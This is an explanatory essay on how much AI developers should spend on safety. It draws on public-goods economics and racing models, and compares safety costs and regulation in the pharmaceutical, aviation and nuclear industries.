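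The economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy in 1954, in a paper that took up "just two and a half pages", according to Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*. Only one person benefits from a sandwich, so the buyer just has to compare that benefit with the price. Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so society should add up all the benefits before comparing them with the cost. If *b*₁ is what the first person or company gains from one more dollar of spending, *b*₂ what the next one gains, and so on, society should keep spending until

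*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ = 1

Suppose a new safety test would cost $1m to develop and would be worth $300,000 to each of four developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but it would be worth $1.2m to the four together, so it is worth developing.

Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the rule applies when the money comes from taxes that don't distort people's choices. Most taxes do distort them, for example by discouraging work, so the rule needs adjusting. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.50, the last dollar of public spending should produce about $1.50 of benefits.

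### Four developers

Suppose four developers share a 10% chance of a disaster. The disaster would cost each of them $200bn, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry, and it would cost outsiders another $200bn. The developers publish their safety research, so the risk depends only on their total spending. As before, spending *X* billion dollars multiplies the risk by e^(−*X*/10).

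One more dollar lowers each developer's expected loss by 2e^(−*X*/10) dollars. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop paying once the total reaches $6.9bn, no matter who spent it. The single company spent the same amount, even though four companies now have $200bn each at stake.

At that point, another dollar would save $1 for each of the four developers and $1 for outsiders, or $5 in all. If the developers acted as one company, they would add up their four benefits and spend until 8e^(−*X*/10) = 1, which gives 10 × ln 8, or $20.8bn. Samuelson's condition also includes the benefit to outsiders, which raises the best total for society to 10 × ln 10, or $23.0bn.

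| Who decides | Losses counted | Total safety spending | Risk left | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends | None | $0 | 10% | $100bn |
| Each developer alone | $200bn | $6.9bn | 5% | $56.9bn |
| Four developers together | $800bn | $20.8bn | 1.25% | $33.3bn |
| Society | $1,000bn | $23.0bn | 1% | $33.0bn |

If each developer has revenue of $50bn a year, these budgets are 3.5%, 10.4% and 11.5% of one year's combined revenue. Spread over five years of danger, they are 0.7%, 2.1% and 2.3% of each year's combined revenue.

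Most of the shortfall arises because the developers ignore one another's losses. An agreement among the four would add $13.9bn, and counting outsiders' losses would add another $2.2bn. The second figure is small because outsiders suffer just a fifth of the damage in the example. If outsiders stood to lose $4 trillion, the developers would still agree on $20.8bn, while society would want $38.7bn.

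All four developers would benefit from the agreement. If they split the $20.8bn equally, each pays $5.2bn and has a remaining expected loss of $2.5bn, for a total of $7.7bn. Without the agreement, if they split the $6.9bn equally, each developer's total is $11.7bn. But a developer that secretly paid nothing while the other three kept paying would save $5.2bn, and its expected loss would rise by only $1.7bn. If all four act on this incentive, their combined spending returns to $6.9bn.

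Developers acting alone could split the $6.9bn unequally. If one of them had $300bn to lose instead of $200bn, it would want total spending of $11.0bn and would pay all of it, because the others would be satisfied with less. A developer with a much larger safety budget than its rivals may therefore just have more to lose.

The example probably overstates how much developers' interests overlap. After a disaster at one company, some of its customers might move to a rival, which would then lose less than $200bn and have less reason to pay for prevention.

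### Filters and the least careful developer

Published research, including tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability tools, fits this model well. A company's own misuse filters don't fit it well, because they cover only its own models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But someone refused by those models can still try another company's.

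Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from "weakest link" systems, where it depends on whoever makes the least effort. Misuse filters are close to a weakest-link system when criminals can choose between chatbots.

Suppose the risk in the example depends only on the smallest safety budget among the four developers. If that budget is *m* billion dollars, the risk is 10% × e^(−*m*/10). Free riding no longer works, because a developer that spends less than the others raises the risk for itself too. Each is willing to match its rivals up to $6.9bn. But spending more than the lowest-spending rival doesn't reduce the risk, so if one developer spends $1bn, the others' best response is to spend $1bn too. The developers could settle at any common level from zero to $6.9bn, depending on what they expect from one another.

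Even if all four developers spend $6.9bn each, the risk falls only to 5%. Together they pay $27.7bn for a reduction that would cost $6.9bn if the research were published, because each has to do the work separately. Society would want each developer to spend $9.2bn, or $36.7bn in total, which would leave a risk of 4%.

One developer with little to lose could also make everyone else's safety spending useless. If it had only $50bn at stake, it would spend nothing, and the risk would stay at 10% whatever the other three did. For this kind of danger, the lowest safety budget is much more informative than the industry's average safety share.

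### How racing makes safety more expensive

So far, a dollar of safety spending has cost a developer one dollar. In a race it costs more, because the chips and researchers it pays for are not working on the next model, and a developer that falls behind may lose customers. Suppose each dollar spent on published safety research also costs a developer 50 cents of expected profit. The developers will then stop when 2e^(−*X*/10) = 1.5, at a total of $2.9bn, which leaves a risk of 7.5%. If the lost profit is a full dollar on top of the dollar spent, they will spend nothing.

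If a rival gains all of that lost profit, the four developers as a group are no poorer. Racing has reduced their safety spending, but the best total for the group is still $20.8bn.

Competition can still encourage safety work that customers pay for. On catastrophic risks, though, Trout cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's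 AI works, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its victory is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

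*s* = µ/(*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, two teams choose complete safety, but five still face a 60% chance of disaster.

In this model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When each of two teams knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

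### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms as dividing limited resources between safety and the speed at which they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the share spent on speed rises and the share spent on safety falls.

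When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so the firm may as well stay in and try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. When there are only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety. In that case, limiting access to chips could make AGI less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by committing to slower, safer development, as long as the rivals believe the commitment.

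### When rivals hold back without a rule

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge.

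A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves. When both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. When both keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow at only *g* times that rate, so holding back costs them (1 − *g*)(α − β) of growth. Fudenberg and Koh compare this cost with the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster:

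- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint, because either would do better by racing.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain restraint but not an all-out race. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.
- In between, either outcome can last.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off holding back. But a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 times its starting profit rate if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 times if it keeps racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going, so the outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other.

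Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both limits fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant danger of 0.9 is then enough to rule out an all-out race. Safety spending might therefore both make AI safer and make developers more willing to slow down. However, safety knowledge in this model advances without anyone paying for it, so we can't use the model to predict whether firms would fund the research or wait for others to do so.

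Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that hides its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival reacts, so at intermediate levels of danger the firms hold back only if that delay is short. The earlier finding that information makes races more dangerous seems to contradict this, but it comes from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams choose their safety level only once and can't speed up in response to a rival. Real developers can change course from month to month, which makes the case for openness more convincing.

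### The prize and the shared danger

A developer might hurry because it wants to win the market or because it ignores the danger its speed creates for others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes. Its model has the same starting point as Gan's study of compute, with 18 months of rapid progress and a 75% chance of catastrophe, but includes three competing developers. A common rule that maximized their combined payoff would extend the period of rapid progress to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

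Gan asks how much a one-month delay must reduce the total hazard *H* for a developer to accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing developer requires about 0.083, of which 0.0025 is because it prefers earlier profits, 0.005 is because it ignores the danger to its rivals, and 0.075 is because it is competing for the prize.

The prize also causes most of the extra risk when the danger is high, but its exact share depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each developer count all the danger it creates cuts the risk to 33%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed. The extra risk is the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, and the table gives the prize's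 share of it.

| Chance of catastrophe when developers race | Prize's share if Gan removes it first | Prize's share if Gan removes it second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These results depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, then made the competition for the prize strong enough to produce that figure, because the other causes were too weak to explain it. The 69-month figure is not a recommendation, because the developers' combined payoff leaves out what customers lose by waiting. If the rule could delay progress by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

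The model also suggests that racing can undo part of the benefit of a required safety share. When Gan raises safety from 5% to 25% of every developer's compute, the developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4%. Real developers would probably speed up less, since those shares leave no compute for paying customers. In the model, developers also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter more productive. The risk would fall to 63% at the original speed, but with the faster race it falls only to 66%.

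One developer can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it cuts capability research almost to zero, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

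### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. They competed in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

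The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference. One caption reports more unsafe choices in the higher-risk groups, but the regressions and discussion point to fewer.

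Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. This was the clearest pattern, but it came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a simple analysis and about 1.8 times as high in a fuller one. In the planned analysis, they were only about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

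The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis but had no clear effect in another. If a player had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, being further ahead slightly raised the odds of that player choosing unsafe again.

The rules also gave players a strong reason to get slightly ahead. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ends with 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and averages about 99 points. Real developers are unlikely to win a whole market by such a small margin.

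A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment could not test whether people hold back when a disaster would hurt everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the results cannot show how much competition added to risk-taking. The experiment gives some evidence that people act recklessly when their rivals do, but it gives very little evidence about how far companies with boards, lawyers and regulators would cut their safety budgets.

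### Whether shared danger produces restraint

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher argues that this is wrong if the shared danger is large enough. Let *q* be the chance that the first superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, *W* the value of winning, and *D* the cost of the catastrophe. If the other side has paused, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is less than zero, the value of both sides pausing, when

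*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

Above that level of risk, neither side wants to build as long as the other doesn't. The level is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. But each side will still race if it expects the other to, so each needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

The argument is more persuasive for people than for companies. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so a developer with $200bn to lose and $1 trillion to gain would hold back only if the risk were above 83%. Its executives might stop at a much lower risk if they thought about their own lives and families. A commenter on the post pointed out that personal motives can also favour racing, since someone who expects superintelligent AI to cure ageing may see winning as a matter of life and death.

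Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow a race already under way. In the model, a developer that waits expects its rival to go ahead, so it faces the catastrophe either way and the cost of the catastrophe cancels out when it compares its options. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, in which restraint can last if the cost of misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

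The disagreement is mostly about whether a rival would stop if you did. Tan assumes it wouldn't. That assumption is too pessimistic if developers can see and respond to what the others are doing, but it may be realistic if each learns about its rivals' progress only when they release a new model. Regular audited reports on compute, like those Dean and Larsen propose, would give developers a better reason to believe that their rivals had slowed down.

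## What pharmaceuticals, aviation and nuclear power spend on safety

No US law requires drug companies, aircraft makers or nuclear reactor owners to spend a set percentage of their revenue on safety. They and their rivals have to meet a standard before they can sell anything, so they have much less to gain from cutting safety work than an AI developer in a race does. These industries therefore have little reason to calculate the share of revenue they spend on safety. Outsiders can estimate it for parts of each industry, but the estimate for drugs varies by a factor of nine depending on what counts as safety.

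### What drug trials pay for

US drug rules grew out of disasters. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to show that a drug worked.

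A drug company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, which is called the nonclinical stage. Phase 1 trials then look for safe doses in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups. Some trials, known as phase 4, continue after the drug is on sale. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses trial contracts signed between 2000 and 2018 to estimate what each stage costs.

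| Stage | Average patients per trial | Cost for one approved drug | Share of that cost | Share when failed drugs are included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | – | $11.8m | 6.8% | 27.0% |
| Phase 1 | 51 | $7.1m | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | $21.0m | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | $89.3m | 51.7% | 29.9% |
| Regulator's review | – | $2.6m | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Phase 4 | 708 | $40.9m | 23.7% | 7.9% |
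| Total | – | $172.7m | 100% | 100% |

The last column differs because most drugs fail. Only about one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, so a company pays for about eight sets of phase 1 trials to get one product. Including failures raises the average cost of an approved drug from $172.7m to $515.8m. Adding the 11% a year that the company's investors could have earned elsewhere raises the cost to $879.3m and reduces phase 4's share to 4%.

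The last column better shows how a company's R&D budget is divided, because that budget also pays for the drugs that fail. No stage is purely a safety cost, though phase 1 comes closest. If only phase 1 counts, safety accounts for 11% of the cost of developing drugs. If the nonclinical stage and phase 4 count too, the share is 46%. A critic could also argue for 100%, because the law forbids selling a drug that hasn't been through the whole process.

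These shares are easier to compare with AI as percentages of revenue. Sertkaya and colleagues found that the drug industry spent 17.7% of its sales revenue on R&D in 2019, up from 11.9% in 2008. If R&D budgets follow the proportions in the table, safety took about 2% of sales on the narrowest count, 8% on the middle one and 17.7% on the widest.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of drug. Phase 4 accounts for 6% of the direct cost of a painkiller or anaesthetic and 53% of the direct cost of a drug for the digestive system. The nonclinical figures are weak because the researchers had no data on individual drugs and applied a ratio from an older study. A few very expensive programmes also raise the average cost above that of a typical drug, as Applied Clinical Trials (2025) reported about a later study.

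### Why nobody can separate safety from efficacy

A phase 3 trial collects evidence on benefits and side effects from the same patients at the same visits. The number of patients depends mostly on how many are needed to detect the benefit. *Phase 3 Trial Costs Estimated at $19M, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2018) describes a study of 138 trials in which costs rose when companies needed more patients to detect a difference from a placebo or a rival drug. Those extra patients also make side effects easier to detect, but it is impossible to say how much of a trial's cost was for that purpose.

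Regulators also have to know how well a drug works to judge whether it is safe enough, because doctors accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would never accept from a headache pill. A drug that does nothing can be dangerous too, if patients take it instead of one that works.

Even large trials miss rare harms. Three phase 3 trials of 630 people each enroll about 1,900 patients in total. Even if all of them took the new drug, the trials would have only a 17% chance of finding even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. If ten million people later took the drug, it would harm about 1,000 of them.

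Companies and regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, because a trial testing whether it prevented colon polyps had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85bn to settle claims.

The $40.9m for phase 4 covers only trials. It leaves out the cost of the staff who collect and investigate doctors' and patients' reports of side effects. Monitoring therefore costs more than the table shows, but it's hard to know how much more because companies don't usually publish this staff cost separately.

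### The drug regulator's fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for its drug approval work since 1992. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, a company will pay $4.6m in the 2027 financial year to submit a drug that needs clinical data, and $417,000 a year for each approved product. The application fee is less than 1% of the $515.8m average cost of developing a drug.

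Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's review of new drugs. In fiscal year 2025, the agency spent $1.36bn from fees and $399m of public money on this work, so companies paid 77%, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees also provide 73% of the $2.5bn that the FDA's whole human drugs programme has for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

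A formula in law sets the total the FDA collects in user fees. The FDA starts with the previous year's amount and adds inflation, expected growth in its workload and the cost of new staff that Congress has approved. It raises the total if its reserves would cover less than ten weeks of work, and lowers it if they would cover more than fourteen. It collects 80% of the total from annual product fees and 20% from application fees. For fiscal 2027 the starting amount is $1.515bn, nearly 6% more than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

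Two features of this system would matter in designing a similar one for AI. The FDA pools the fees, so a company doesn't buy its own review. Congress also requires the agency to spend at least as much public money on reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation, which stops fees from replacing taxes. The minimum for 2025 was $288m.

The FDA collected $1.46bn in fees in 2025, about a third of 1% of what large drug companies sold in 2019. Not all of that money paid for safety, because one purpose of the fees is to get drugs approved faster.

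### One failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight for each way that an aircraft's systems could fail. The limit is often quoted as if it applied to the whole aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts system failures by how much harm they would do.

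| Type of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

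British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all system faults together. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

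Suppose an airliner model has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening in that time. If the model had 100 such possible failures, about nine would happen on average. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It keeps them because experience has shown that they work well enough alongside its other rules.

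The most important of those rules is that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. The FAA makes an exception only if the failure is physically implausible or would be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to provide a backup.

Aircraft manufacturers cannot test directly whether a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident, they would need about three billion flight hours without one, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft a thousand years. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate the chance that several fail together.

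That calculation holds only if the parts fail independently. If each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause, such as a software bug, both computers will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes such as fires, leaks and design errors.

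Complex software may have more possible states than anyone can test. The FAA addresses this with development assurance, a process in which engineers write down what the software must do, check that the requirements are complete and verify that the design meets them. The process has to be more rigorous when a fault could do more harm.

### What aviation safety costs

Aircraft makers don't publish a certification figure that outsiders could use as the share spent on safety. Much of the work would happen anyway, because test flights check the performance the airline is paying for as well as safety. Some of the largest safety costs are built into the aircraft. A backup hydraulic system raises the price the airline pays for the aircraft, and its weight adds to the fuel bill for decades.

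It is also hard to say how much of the regulator's budget goes to safety. In the 2024 financial year Congress gave the FAA about $12.7bn for operations. It set aside at least $1.7bn of this, or 14%, for what the law calls aviation safety, which includes certification and inspections. Another $9.4bn went to air traffic control, whose main job is to stop aircraft from hitting one another. If that also counts as safety spending, the share rises to 88%.

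A presidential order from 1993 tells US agencies, including the FAA, to adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs. At $10m per death avoided, a rule that costs $500m has to prevent at least 50 deaths, unless it has other benefits.

Cost-benefit comparisons affect who gets protected. When the FAA tightened the limits on pilots' working hours in 2011, it left out cargo airlines because including them would have cost far more than the estimated benefit. A tired pilot is just as likely to crash a cargo plane, but fewer people are on board. In 2005 the agency decided not to require separate safety seats for children under two. Parents would have needed to buy another ticket, and the FAA expected some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

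### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this. But Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. This misclassification made it acceptable to use only one sensor.

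More spending on safety might not have helped. The aircraft already carried two of these sensors, and Boeing's eventual fix included making the software compare their readings. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the new software. It was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a $1m discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

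At $10m per death, the 346 lives lost in the 737 MAX crashes were worth about $3.5bn. By January 2020 Boeing put its own costs from the crisis at more than $18bn, largely because regulators had grounded the aircraft. A company that expected to lose five times the value of the lives should have had ample reason to be careful, but Boeing misjudged the risk.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5bn, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Congress had already passed a law to tighten certification. The law required the FAA to make manufacturers document failures clearly, including how quickly pilots would have to respond, and the FAA issued guidance on this in 2024.

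### Reactor fees, inspections and insurance

US nuclear reactor operators pay for most of their own regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out how the regulator will raise $818.8m of its $971.5m budget from the companies it oversees. The commission charges $337 an hour for work such as inspections and licence reviews, then divides the remaining cost of regulating power reactors equally among all 95, which comes to $5.55m each. A further $325,000 for spent fuel and decommissioning brings the annual fee to $5.88m per reactor.

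The annual fee is about 1.5% of revenue for a large reactor that sells 8 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year at $50 each, and about 3% for a reactor half that size. The fee doesn't depend on how dangerous a reactor is, though one with many problems will need more inspections and pay more in hourly charges. If several reactors closed and the regulator's costs stayed the same, the rest would have to pay more.

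The fee is only a small part of what a reactor owner spends on safety. The owner also pays for guards, backup generators, operator training and much of the maintenance. Company accounts don't separate these expenses from the ordinary cost of producing electricity, so there is no reliable total, as with drugs and aircraft.

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and grade how well it is run. The institute keeps the grades confidential, but insurers take them into account when setting premiums, so a poor grade raises a plant's insurance costs.

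Reactor owners had good reason to pay for this. Three Mile Island led to tougher rules for every plant, and a long break in the construction of new ones followed. The owners' position was close to that of the four AI developers in the example, who all lose money if one of them has a disaster. But most US electricity companies then had local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant run safely. AI developers have much more to lose by sharing what they know.

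Accident insurance gives each owner a further stake in the others' safety. The Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, requires the owner of every large reactor to carry ordinary insurance, now $500m per reactor. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, up to about $166m per reactor. The total available is about $16bn.

This arrangement guarantees victims far more money than one bankrupt electricity company could pay, but it would fall well short in the worst case. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190bn, nearly twelve times as much as the US pool. The law caps the industry's liability at the pool and leaves Congress to decide what to do about damage beyond it, which deliberately makes reactor owners partly judgment-proof.

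### How much of the cost of reactors is due to safety rules

Nuclear power is the usual example of safety rules making an industry too expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 US plants and found that the cost of building one more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas most technologies become cheaper with practice. Costs rose even among plants with the same standard design, and in three of the four designs studied, the first plant was the cheapest.

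The researchers attributed about 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 for one common type of plant to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than to the labour, materials and equipment that went into the plant itself. A government database from the time listed new safety rules among the causes. Designs kept changing in response to the rules, so workers had to redo finished work, and their morale suffered.

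Eash-Gates and colleagues measured the effect of safety rules more directly by studying the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff interfering with work on site, such as when an inspection held up construction. They attributed about 40% to other declines in workers' performance and 30% to changes that required research and development.

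The 30% for safety interference is a minimum, because some of the other causes also involved safety. For example, one new design could cool the reactor in an emergency with little help from its operators, but it needed a steel shell five times as thick. If all the research and development was for safety, safety accounts for about 60%. Both figures cover only the direct cost of a building that made up 3% to 4% of plant costs in 1976 and 1987, so they can't be applied to a whole plant.

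Poor management also raised costs. In a survey from that period, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and missing materials and tools accounted for about a quarter of the wasted time. At two recent US projects, workers installed concrete at an eighth to a thirteenth of the speed that industry guidelines assumed. MIT News, summarising the study, described safety rules as only one of many reasons for the extra cost.

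Some of the money spent on meeting safety rules probably bought little safety. If a crew has to tear out a wall and rebuild it because the rules have changed, the owner pays for two walls but gets the protection of only one. Rules that stayed the same during construction would have provided similar protection for less money. But some of the changes after Three Mile Island corrected real weaknesses in control rooms and training, and nobody can observe the accidents they prevented.

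### Whether the standard comes first

People who oppose a fixed safety share for AI sometimes argue that dangerous industries choose a standard and spend whatever it takes to meet it, so nobody needs to choose the share. This is mostly true of the companies that make the products.

A fixed percentage would work badly for drug trials. The study Brennan reported found that the most expensive trials cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest, although all of them had to provide convincing evidence that a drug worked. The median trial cost $19m. If the law had required companies to spend a fixed share of R&D on trials, some would have paid for more patients than they needed, while others would have ended trials before learning whether the drug worked.

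But cost affects the standard itself. Regulators based the one-in-a-billion limit on the accident rate they expected in the 1960s, so it reflected what the industry could already achieve. Later aviation rules have had to pass a cost-benefit test. In nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure what the law calls adequate protection of the public, whatever the cost. To demand more of an existing plant, however, it usually has to show that a substantial gain in safety justifies the expense.

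Suppose a change to a reactor would cost $100m and lower the yearly chance of a $100bn accident by 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years, the change would prevent $40m of expected damage, which is less than its cost, so it would fail a cost-benefit test. If it lowered the chance by 1 in 10,000, it would prevent $400m and pass.

The regulators' own budgets don't follow the rule. Congress decides how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can spend, and a formula largely determines the FDA's income from fees. By law, a reactor's annual fee should not exceed its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, as far as practicable. In 2026 the Commission added fixed caps on what it can charge for some licence reviews, however hard the reactor is to assess.

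A company can also respond to an expensive standard by not making the product. US reactors begun after 1970 cost on average 241% more than planned, and in 2017 the owners of a project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending $9bn. Safety rules were only part of the reason. But if a society insists on a standard whatever it costs, some useful products will never be made, including some that would have been safer than the alternatives. Coal plants produced much of the electricity that unbuilt reactors would have supplied, and pollution from those plants killed many people.

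### Whether the same approach would work for AI

The equivalent for AI would be to require each developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, and to let the safety share be whatever that takes. A developer that found a cheaper way to make its model safe could keep the savings, and it would gain nothing by relabelling existing work as safety. But the older industries' approach relies on known failure modes, measurable risk, licensing before sale and slow product cycles, and AI differs on each.

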